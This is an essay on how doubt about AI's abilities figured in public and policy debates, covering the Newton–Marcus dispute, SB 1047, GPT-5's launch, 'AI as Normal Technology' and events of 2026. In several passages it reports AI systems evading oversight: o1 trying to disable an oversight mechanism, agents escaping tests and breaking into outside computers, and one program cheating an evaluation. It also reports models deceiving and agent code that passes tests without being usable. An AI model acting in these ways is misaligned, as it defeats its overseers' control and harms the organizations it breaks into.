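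He said he would call AI real if it was "a genuine innovation" that could probably sustain a large and profitable industry. As evidence, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year, and uses such as catching scams and speeding up the search for new drugs. He summarized the other camp as arguing that language models can't become superintelligent because they only predict, that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will therefore never get their money back. He added to their case a conclusion he thought people rarely stated, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

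Newton complained that such critics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers kept raising the ceiling. Marcus had mocked GPT-2 and GPT-3 for getting questions wrong that GPT-4 then got right. Meanwhile the harm was growing. Amazon's security chief had seen hostile attempts on its systems rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within seven months. OpenAI had reported that its newest model, o1, tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when tests by an outside group, Apollo Research, led it to expect a shutdown. Newton saw no reason to panic over that, since the test more or less invited the model to misbehave. But he feared that people would look at an expensive new version of ChatGPT, see a dying fad, and take a "phony comfort" in the thought that AI would go away.

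Newton was criticizing the inference from "AI is weak" to "there is nothing to worry about". The problem was that he attributed it to Marcus. He admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought Marcus's arguments were very useful to people who did.

Marcus replied within a day. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he called the two camps a "false dichotomy". He accused Newton of overlooking his old point that a stupid AI can still be dangerous, and added that a system that makes things up might choose targets for an army. He had told Newton by email that AGI would come, but not soon. He also wrote that few AI skeptics "are known for comforting people". He rejected responsibility for what others did with his arguments, comparing it to blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers enjoy her music.

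Marcus also agreed with Newton about what to do. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from larger language models, but not "the entire species". He thought people should prepare immediately if there was even a 5% chance that he was wrong, and he wanted a global treaty, which he expected to take about ten years to negotiate. Many of the skeptics who said "not yet" in 2015 and 2016 had left out how long preparation takes. Because Marcus included an estimate, he could doubt AI's abilities and still argue for acting immediately.

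In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, a self-described skeptic who writes about AI and education, examined the people Newton had lumped together. He described eight groups besides Marcus and asked whether the members of each thought AI was fake or sucked. For seven groups, his answer was no. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet doubted that bigger language models would lead to AGI, but many of them expected AGI by other routes. Teachers worried that students could use AI to avoid thinking, which they couldn't do if it were fake. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues saw AI's power, and the power of its makers, as "significant and dangerous".

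Riley answered "Kind of" for the eighth group, commentators such as the journalist Ed Zitron who thought AI might soon become another failed fad. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the blog Pivot to AI, both from this group.

Riley knows these people and likes many of them, so his sorting is friendly. It includes one group that doesn't fit the claim that skeptics all see grave danger. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI is useful, sometimes harmful, and not powerful enough to kill everyone. Newton had no label for this view either.

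Karpf explained how a product can be dangerous because it works badly. He distinguished technology that works as intended but has unexpected results when everybody uses it from technology that spreads into important institutions with its faults unfixed. His example of the second kind was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to tell police where somebody has fired a gun. In 2012 journalists assumed it worked and asked whether it threatened privacy. Twelve years later an audit found that it wasted New York police officers' time. By then cities had spent millions of dollars on it, and Karpf wrote that false alarms had led officers to harass innocent people. He feared the same from AI that replaces doctors or steers armed drones before it is good enough.

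This danger grows as people overestimate AI, so in the case Karpf describes, doubt is a kind of safety measure. Doubt helps less against AI that does work, because a skeptic who only checks whether products work as advertised won't be ready for one that does.

Newton's critics also disagreed with him about whom to trust. He gave weight to the "internal" critics because they knew the technology. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argued that the industry "cultivates its own critics who obscure the root of the problem", which extended the marketing argument to the people Newton had met in Berkeley. Both points are fair, because people inside AI companies had seen more than outsiders had and also had more money at stake.

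Newton defended himself in *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, accused him of caricaturing the skeptics a second time, but conceded that his concern about superintelligence was legitimate. Marcus argued that the best defense against it had to start with a realistic estimate of how much time was left. Newton's forecast about the technology was better. Marcus stressed how small the latest gains had been, but within eight months a language model was solving olympiad problems that most mathematics students could not solve.

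Newton was right about the ceiling, but his labels were still misleading. "Real" and "fake" describe what AI can do, and Newton counted AI as real if it could support a profitable industry, which is a much lower bar than AGI. "Dangerous" describes the harm AI could do, and "sucks" isn't its opposite, since it can mean that a product works badly or that it is bad for the world. By pairing "real" with "dangerous" and "fake" with "sucks", Newton made it look as though anyone who thought AI overrated must also think it harmless. He knew that wasn't true, because he ended his essay by saying that both crowds agreed AI "could go really, really badly".

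The labels stayed in use after the quarrel ended. The following year, Max Read's *The AI backlash backlash* treated Newton's essay as an early sign of a turn against AI's critics. Read thought that for many people AI had come to stand for a technology industry with too much power, so anyone who admitted to using it, especially in creative work, could expect abuse. Under those conditions, saying that AI didn't work was partly a way of showing which side one was on.

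## 2018 to 2025: doubt as an argument against regulation

Newton worried that doubt about AI's abilities made people complacent. Six years earlier, Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had asked whether some people might spread such doubt to keep governments from regulating AI. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) defines politicized skepticism as publicly expressing doubt for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. Intellectual skepticism, which research depends on, aims at understanding, though the same remark can serve both purposes.

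His main precedent was tobacco. From the 1950s, cigarette companies argued that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, so governments should not regulate cigarettes. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed that the climate was changing while the company publicly cast doubt on it. The strategy works even if nobody believes the product is safe, because it only has to make the question seem unsettled.

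Baum saw hints of politicized doubt about superintelligence among academics who wanted to protect their field's reputation and funding, public intellectuals such as Steven Pinker who had a story of human progress to defend, and technology executives who might want to avoid regulation. He expected companies mainly to question the danger and promote the benefits, and academics to question whether superintelligence was possible. He thought such doubt could be even more effective than the tobacco industry's, because the people who know most about AI also build it, and because nobody can run a decisive experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

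Baum did not say this was already happening on a large scale. Much of the doubt looked like honest debate to him, and he knew of no advertising campaigns. In a survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. He took no side on whether the skeptics were right.

His prediction is hard to check because it is about people's intentions. Historians can be confident about the tobacco companies' intentions because they have the companies' internal papers, including a 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product". Nobody has published anything comparable from an AI company. It is easier to find out whether people with money at stake used doubt to oppose regulation, and whether their case depended on that doubt.

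### Andreessen: powerful and harmless

A week after the extinction statement of May 2023, Marc Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He did not doubt AI's power, and wrote that every child would have a tutor that was "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable". SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) described his picture of AI as almost utopian. In terms of the earlier formula, he thought *p* was high and *q* was close to zero.

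Andreessen's main reason was that a machine is not alive. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you," he wrote, and he thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. LeCun and Zador had made a similar argument in 2019, and Russell's coffee robot example answers both. Andreessen also asked those who warned of extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis?" That was a fair challenge in 2023, when there were few relevant experiments, but he offered no test of his own claim that machines would never develop dangerous aims.

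He explained the warnings with an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. In his version, the Baptists were the sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers were executives who hoped that regulation would protect them from competitors. This is a version of the marketing argument in which the warnings are used to promote regulation.

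Andreessen was open about his political purpose. He told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). His firm introduced a podcast on the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), by saying that he explains why the free market should decide AI's future. His stated aim of changing policy makes his skepticism at least partly political by Baum's definition, even though he probably believed everything he wrote. He also questioned the danger and advertised the benefits, as Baum had expected companies to do.

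### California's SB 1047

The following year, opponents of regulation had a specific bill to oppose, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to California's attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The attorney general could have sued them if a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered extreme harms, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

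Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and supported SB 1047, thought the bill's safety requirement was less demanding than it sounded. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he summarized most of the requirement as having a policy, telling the state what it is, and following it.

The opponents made several quite different objections.

| Objection | Who made it | Does it depend on doubt about AI's abilities? |
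|---|---|---|
| It creates liability for "science-fiction risks" | Andrew Ng | Largely |
| It is "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" | Zoe Lofgren, member of Congress | Partly |
| It would hurt university research and freely available models | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | No |
| The federal government should set the rules | OpenAI | No |
| The size of a model is a poor guide to its danger | Governor Gavin Newsom | No |

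Ng had once compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Now he called the risks science fiction, which was a weaker objection because cyberattacks costing more than $500 million had already happened. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia, did about $10 billion of damage. Ng could reasonably doubt that a language model would give much help with such an attack. But if he was right, developers would almost never have had to pay for one, and the bill would mainly have required them to do paperwork. He could still argue that developers can't predict what a court will decide, and that this uncertainty alone would discourage them from giving their models away.

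Lofgren applied the distraction argument to the bill, complaining that it largely ignored risks that people could already demonstrate, such as discrimination and deepfakes. That is a reason to pass other bills as well, but it justifies rejecting this one only if passing it would have left the legislature less willing to act on other risks. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before his decision.

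Views about AI's abilities didn't always predict positions on the bill. Gary Marcus doubted those abilities but urged Newsom to sign it, and OpenAI opposed it even though the company was trying to build AGI.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the state assembly had passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 and that the Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) expresses almost no doubt about AI's abilities. He wrote that these abilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before it acted. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve".

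Newsom had two main complaints about the bill. It ignored smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous, so it could give people a false sense of security. It also applied the same strict standards to a large model whether the model was doing something trivial or making critical decisions. Senator Wiener's office published his complaint that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, because if small models are dangerous, the natural remedy is to add them to the bill. Newsom's second complaint is more persuasive as a reason to regulate uses of AI, but regulating uses doesn't help with a model that is dangerous regardless of its intended use.

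Newsom also wanted any law to follow "empirical evidence and science". That standard is reasonable for most products, but it is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, and Newsom had just said that nobody should wait for one. (A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.)

Baum's prediction was only moderately accurate for SB 1047. Some opponents of the bill called the risks hypothetical, including Yann LeCun, who blamed "delusional think-tanks" for the concern. But unlike the tobacco companies, which relied mainly on doubt, the opponents could have made their case without it.

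### The disappointing launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Users complained that it was colder than the previous model, and OpenAI had to bring the old one back. Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took the main point to be that one model was unlikely to dominate the others. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full, he wrote that the doomers had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.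 Instead, he said, the best models scored about the same, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that predictions of massive job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

His observations were mostly accurate, but they would count heavily against the doomers only if the doomers had expected one model to pull ahead by August 2025. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of the kind he had in mind, came out that April and predicted that AI would take over AI research in 2027. Its forecasters and Sacks would both have expected a close race in the summer of 2025, so the race could not show which of them was right.

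The close race is better evidence against one part of Bostrom's argument, the prediction that a single project might get far enough ahead to control the world. Sacks thought several strong companies would balance one another, and he most feared an alliance of corporate and state power. If the worry is instead that nobody knows how to control a very capable machine, five companies racing to build one are no safer than one company, and each has less time for precautions. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

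The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post and agreed with Sacks, although he was "quite pleased" with GPT-5. He thought GPT-5 counted against both the destructive and the utopian extremes.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (Mowshowitz, 2025) compared this to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great war had been a fever dream because no war had come yet. Mowshowitz granted that Krishnan might be right if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but government policy has to cover a longer period. He also quoted a commentator called Prinz, who pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name "GPT-5" to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for the experimental model that had just reached gold-medal standard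 at the mathematical olympiad. People might then have drawn a different conclusion about AGI from the same technology.

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* had a similar explanation for the disappointment. People expected each new number to mean a much bigger model, and GPT-5 wasn't one. The newsletter also pointed to measurements by METR, a research group that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. GPT-4 managed tasks of about five minutes in March 2023. If the length doubles every seven months, which was METR's estimate of the trend, then 29 months later it should be

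$$5 \times 2^{29/7} \approx 88 \text{ minutes}$$

METR's figure for GPT-5 was about 137 minutes, which put the model somewhat ahead of schedule even though it had supposedly disproved rapid progress. However, these are mostly programming tasks that a computer can mark. Transformer noted in the same issue that METR had found agents' code often passed the tests but still needed work before anyone could use it. Transformer most feared that people like Sacks would have a "false sense of security".

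Marcus drew a different policy conclusion from the same release. In the *New York Times*, under the headline "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", he wrote that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. He called for more regulation to deal with harms such as misinformation and cybercrime. Mowshowitz complained that readers would think AGI was very far off, when Marcus's own estimate was 8 to 15 years.

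GPT-5 can't have been the reason for the administration's policy, which was already seven months old. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The advisers used GPT-5 to defend a position that the administration had already taken. (The administration began to reconsider in 2026, when a new model alarmed its security officials, although Trump went on calling the fear of extinction a hoax.)

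### What is known about motives

Some financial interests are on record. Andreessen's fund invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a count by The Information that TIME reported. Krishnan was a partner at the fund before he joined the White House, according to his Milken Institute biography. In August 2025 the fund and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who opposed strict AI laws. Baum had found no spending on a similar scale in 2018. But the money funded opposition to regulation, and doubt about superintelligence was not the group's main message.

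Nobody has shown that any of these people privately believed AI was more dangerous than they said. Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating the chipmaker Nvidia's talking points almost word for word, and hoped Krishnan's remark was rhetoric because he could not see how someone so well informed could believe it. Sacks accused the other side of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". These are guesses about what other people think. An investor who expects AI to do enormous good will put money into it and oppose laws that slow it down, so his investments are consistent with both sincerity and greed.

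Some people with no AI company to protect reached similar conclusions. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, opposed licenses for training advanced AI because he doubted its abilities. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), he wrote that training data and money might run out, and that present methods still produced systems that invented basic facts. In that case, licenses would burden small companies heavily and achieve very little. He was not against regulation in general. He complained that the AI companies' voluntary promises to the White House covered only future models more powerful than any in use, which left the companies with few obligations for the products they were already selling.

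### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the fullest case for basing policy on doubt about AI's speed and power in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They agreed that AI's capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubted that those capabilities would quickly change much outside the laboratory.

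In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separated the invention of a method from the development of products, and both from the slow process of people and organizations learning to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expected progress to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in testing but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis.

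They also thought power mattered more than intelligence. In their view, people are powerful because of their tools and AI is one more tool, so AI should be compared with people who have machines to help them. They made the testable prediction that AI would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goal, a "speculative" risk. They meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They were optimistic because organizations try a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to stories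 about a machine that follows instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the concern that a machine might behave well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that researchers had already seen some deception in leading models, but regarded it as an engineering problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements ruled it out. The example is awkward for them because people took the risk seriously even though it might have been zero. But the astronomers responded by collecting more data, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended for AI.

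They preferred policies that promote resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who may build or have powerful AI. For example, they thought the best defense against criminals using AI to write fraudulent emails was better email filters, because the model can't distinguish a fraud from an advertisement. They thought limits would concentrate power in a few companies and create a single point of failure, since one leaked model would defeat the limits. They supported funding for research on risks, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more. They admitted that making powerful models widely available, as they recommended, could be disastrous if uncontrollable superintelligence was coming.

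The dilemma can be put in a formula. Let *P* be the chance that AI is heading for uncontrollable superintelligence, *G* the harm that limits would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the limits if it isn't. Limits are worthwhile when

$$P \times G > (1 - P) \times C$$

If *G* is a hundred times *C*, that is true whenever *P* is above about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor refused to make this calculation. They argued that nobody has comparable past cases or a precise model for estimating *P*, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about *P*. Their doubts about *G* were a better reply. If many countries and companies know how to build powerful AI, limits won't hold for long, and *G* may be small even if the danger is real.

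### The replies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave the most detailed answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how quickly a technology spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis program, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and within days people were asking it factual questions again. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a doctor who consults a chatbot hasn't handed it the decision.

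Narayanan and Kapoor have more difficulty with the group's next point, that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves. A company that uses AI to do AI research doesn't need a hospital committee's approval or a new factory. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that benefits and risks come mainly from using AI and not from developing it, so a speed-up inside the laboratories did not affect their argument. But it would matter a great deal to their argument if it produced a machine that its developers couldn't control. The dispute therefore comes down to the question Chollet and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2017, which is how much of AI research has to wait for something that can't be hurried.

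The group also mocked the claim that superintelligence is too vague to discuss. By the same reasoning, nobody could say that any machine, even a jumbo jet, is larger than a person, because a long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on how one measures size.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs gradually, but thought its dangers were too new and unpredictable for ordinary policy. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and separated two arguments that readers had conflated. They wrote that slow adoption explains why jobs won't vanish overnight but doesn't protect against misuse, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They instead based their case against limits on whether AI helps defenders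 more than attackers, and on how soon rivals can copy a new model, which they put at a few months.

This makes Kapoor and Narayanan's policy much less dependent on doubt about AI. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could agree that limits would gain only a few months, and still disagree with them about whether those months are worth having. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may still be correct, because a country that slows down its defenses will fall behind its adversaries. Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that the US government had done little to build resilience. If the government follows their advice against limits but still does little to build resilience, the country will have neither limits nor defenses.

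Their argument doesn't support a general case against AI laws. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring. The last is a rule about what happens inside laboratories, and *AI as Normal Technology* had said the main risks lay elsewhere.

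## 2026: the same arguments after AI's advances

By late 2026, people could no longer answer fears about AI just by listing what it couldn't do. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics test FrontierMath, when the research group Epoch AI released it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no other model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In November, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. AI agents could also finish many programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Over the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' computers.

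### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, after about three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 70 million views by the following evening, according to PBS News Hour.

Other people at Anthropic soon added to the alarm, as Franzen (2026) recounted in the VentureBeat article *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies and countries to "pace" the most advanced AI. He warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

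Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed that he believed it himself. But their sincerity doesn't make them right. Their conclusion depends on at least two premises: that AI companies can build superintelligence fairly soon, and that it would probably kill everyone. The people who tried to calm the public differed over which premise they rejected.

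### Denying that the companies can build it

Cal Newport, a computer science professor, rejected the first. In June he had gone on television to ask AI executives to stop what he called "doom trolling" (Amanpour and Company, *Doom Trolling*, 2026). The day after the Anthropic employees' posts, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic "are not able to create superintelligent AI". He said that nobody knew how to build such a machine or whether it was possible, and that if it was, it was "many, many key technical innovations away".

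Nobody can count the innovations missing from a machine that nobody knows how to build, so "many, many" is a guess. Newport also dismissed the companies' hope that AI would design its own successors, because futurists had been repeating the idea since the 1960s. But no program in the 1960s could write a better program, and by 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that build it. One of his readers pointed out that early in the year the best models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, and that by September the best models had solved it. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge more than intelligence.

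Newport still thought that the companies were taking reckless risks, and that they did so because they believed humanity's fate depended on winning a race to superintelligence. He blamed this for the summer's incidents, which he compared to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He expected more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, but nothing like extinction. He called the people who run these companies "far too weird" to reform themselves and wanted somebody to intervene, though he didn't say how.

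In 2015 Andrew Ng had used a similar doubt to explain why he left the subject alone. Newport used it to argue for restraint, because a company pursuing an impossible goal may do a lot of damage in the attempt. His argument would hold even if he is wrong about superintelligence. But he has to assume that belief in superintelligence causes the companies' recklessness, and he allowed that OpenAI's plans to go public might also have contributed. If ordinary competition is the cause, the companies would be just as reckless without that belief. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, similarly blamed the companies' fixation on a "machine god" for making a mundane danger worse.

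Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran who teaches at Stanford, had attacked both premises in late July, several weeks before Coxon resigned. His article in Persuasion was titled *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* and subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." He was replying to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

Taken literally, this is false. Dozens of countries have banned cloning human beings, which nobody is known to have done. Kaplan's argument in the essay itself is better. Anyone could agree on what counts as a cloned baby, but no clear test separates a superintelligent system from other AI, or research that leads to one from research that doesn't. Miotti wanted inspectors to look for large data centers, and Kaplan replied that the same buildings stream movies and process Amazon orders. He thought an effective ban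 would have to stop all advanced AI research. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty, but it would be just as serious if superintelligence were two years away.

Kaplan also argued that self-improvement can't run away, because every process reaches a limit. If a web browser takes ten seconds to fetch a page, he said, a programmer might cut this to one second and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before anybody asks for it. That is true, but the browser becomes a hundred times faster before it reaches that limit. An AI that improved as much could be far more capable than any person.

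Kaplan's argument about goals drew on that week's news. An OpenAI program had got out of its test, then finished its task and reported the results instead of pursuing aims of its own. Kaplan took this as proof that computers have only the aims people give them. "There is no 'them'," he wrote. He described the episode accurately, but it is less reassuring than he thought. Bostrom and Russell feared a machine that would pursue its given goal by means nobody wanted, and Kaplan himself reports that the program broke into another company's systems to "cheat the evaluation". A stronger point in his favor is that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for this test and told the program to look for complicated attacks.

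Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan in October about the summer's incidents for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Kaplan still thought the doomers were wrong, but he wanted independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. That is stricter than SB 1047, which would not have required any developer to get the state's approval.

### Accepting the machine but not the extinction

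Gary Marcus, who had long doubted that language models lead to AGI, mainly attacked the second premise. On September 10, he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that machines were not yet superintelligent but "presumably" would be eventually. He defended Coxon against people who were lying about Coxon's career, and accepted Coxon's account of what people at the companies believed. But he told Cooper, the television host who had just interviewed Coxon, that there was no need to worry about extinction by 2030.

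Marcus's main reason was that nobody had explained how a machine would do it. Even a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would have to find a way, and he had never seen anyone worried about AI address this in a sophisticated way. He thought they underestimated people and knew nothing about war. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. But people know this because they have watched champions beat beginners many times, and nobody has watched a superintelligence fight humanity. Marcus is right to ask for more than an analogy. However, a catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone to count as existential, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future and survive.

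Marcus also blamed the people giving the warnings. He wrote that whenever they "scream that AI is going to kill us all", investors put in billions more, so a decade of such talk had made the AI companies richer and more powerful. This is the marketing argument, except that the people giving the warnings are sincere. He added that none of the safety work they had funded had solved the core problem. If superintelligence is coming and nobody can yet control it, that is a reason to do better safety work, and Marcus has long wanted governments to fund some. In October he told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that companies could not police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

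Carl Franzen of VentureBeat was more afraid that some people would use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" than that AI would kill everyone. Better AI makes his fear of misuse more reasonable. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, published by the conservative site The Daily Wire, points out that most critical infrastructure, such as the systems that run nuclear power plants, has no physical connection to the internet. This limits what a machine can reach, however clever it is, but the protection is imperfect. Around 2010 a sabotage program called Stuxnet damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that was cut off from the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick.

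President Trump was the most dismissive and changed his tone the most. On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). None of this relied on doubt about AI's abilities. He presumably expects AI to be powerful, since he named a task force after superintelligence and worries about China getting ahead.

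### A split on the left

For years many left-wing critics had treated talk of extinction as a distraction or as advertising. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published on September 14 in The Nation, an American left-wing magazine, Futrelle (2026) told readers to stop. He compared the summer's reports to cockroaches, because someone who sees one in the kitchen can assume that there are more. The number of known incidents had kept growing, partly because outside researchers found some that the companies had not disclosed. This is a good reason to think that AI agents misbehave more often than the public knows. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, because frequent misbehavior doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe. But Futrelle's advice to regulate AI aggressively doesn't depend on a risk of extinction.

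Others on the left were not persuaded. In November the blogger Alex Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who feared extinction had so little to do with people who protested against data centers. Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the audience laughed. Marx had called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what the companies' products can do. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, likewise treated the extinction story as one that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the heads of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommended Marcus's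 post to its liberal readers, so a reader on the left could find nearly every position within a few days.

| | Can AI companies build superintelligence? | Is extinction a serious risk? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | No | No | Intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Kaplan | The word has no clear meaning | No | Monitor, test and approve powerful systems |
| Marcus | Somebody will eventually | Not by 2030 | Regulate more strictly |
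| Futrelle | Takes the prospect seriously | Yes | Regulate aggressively |
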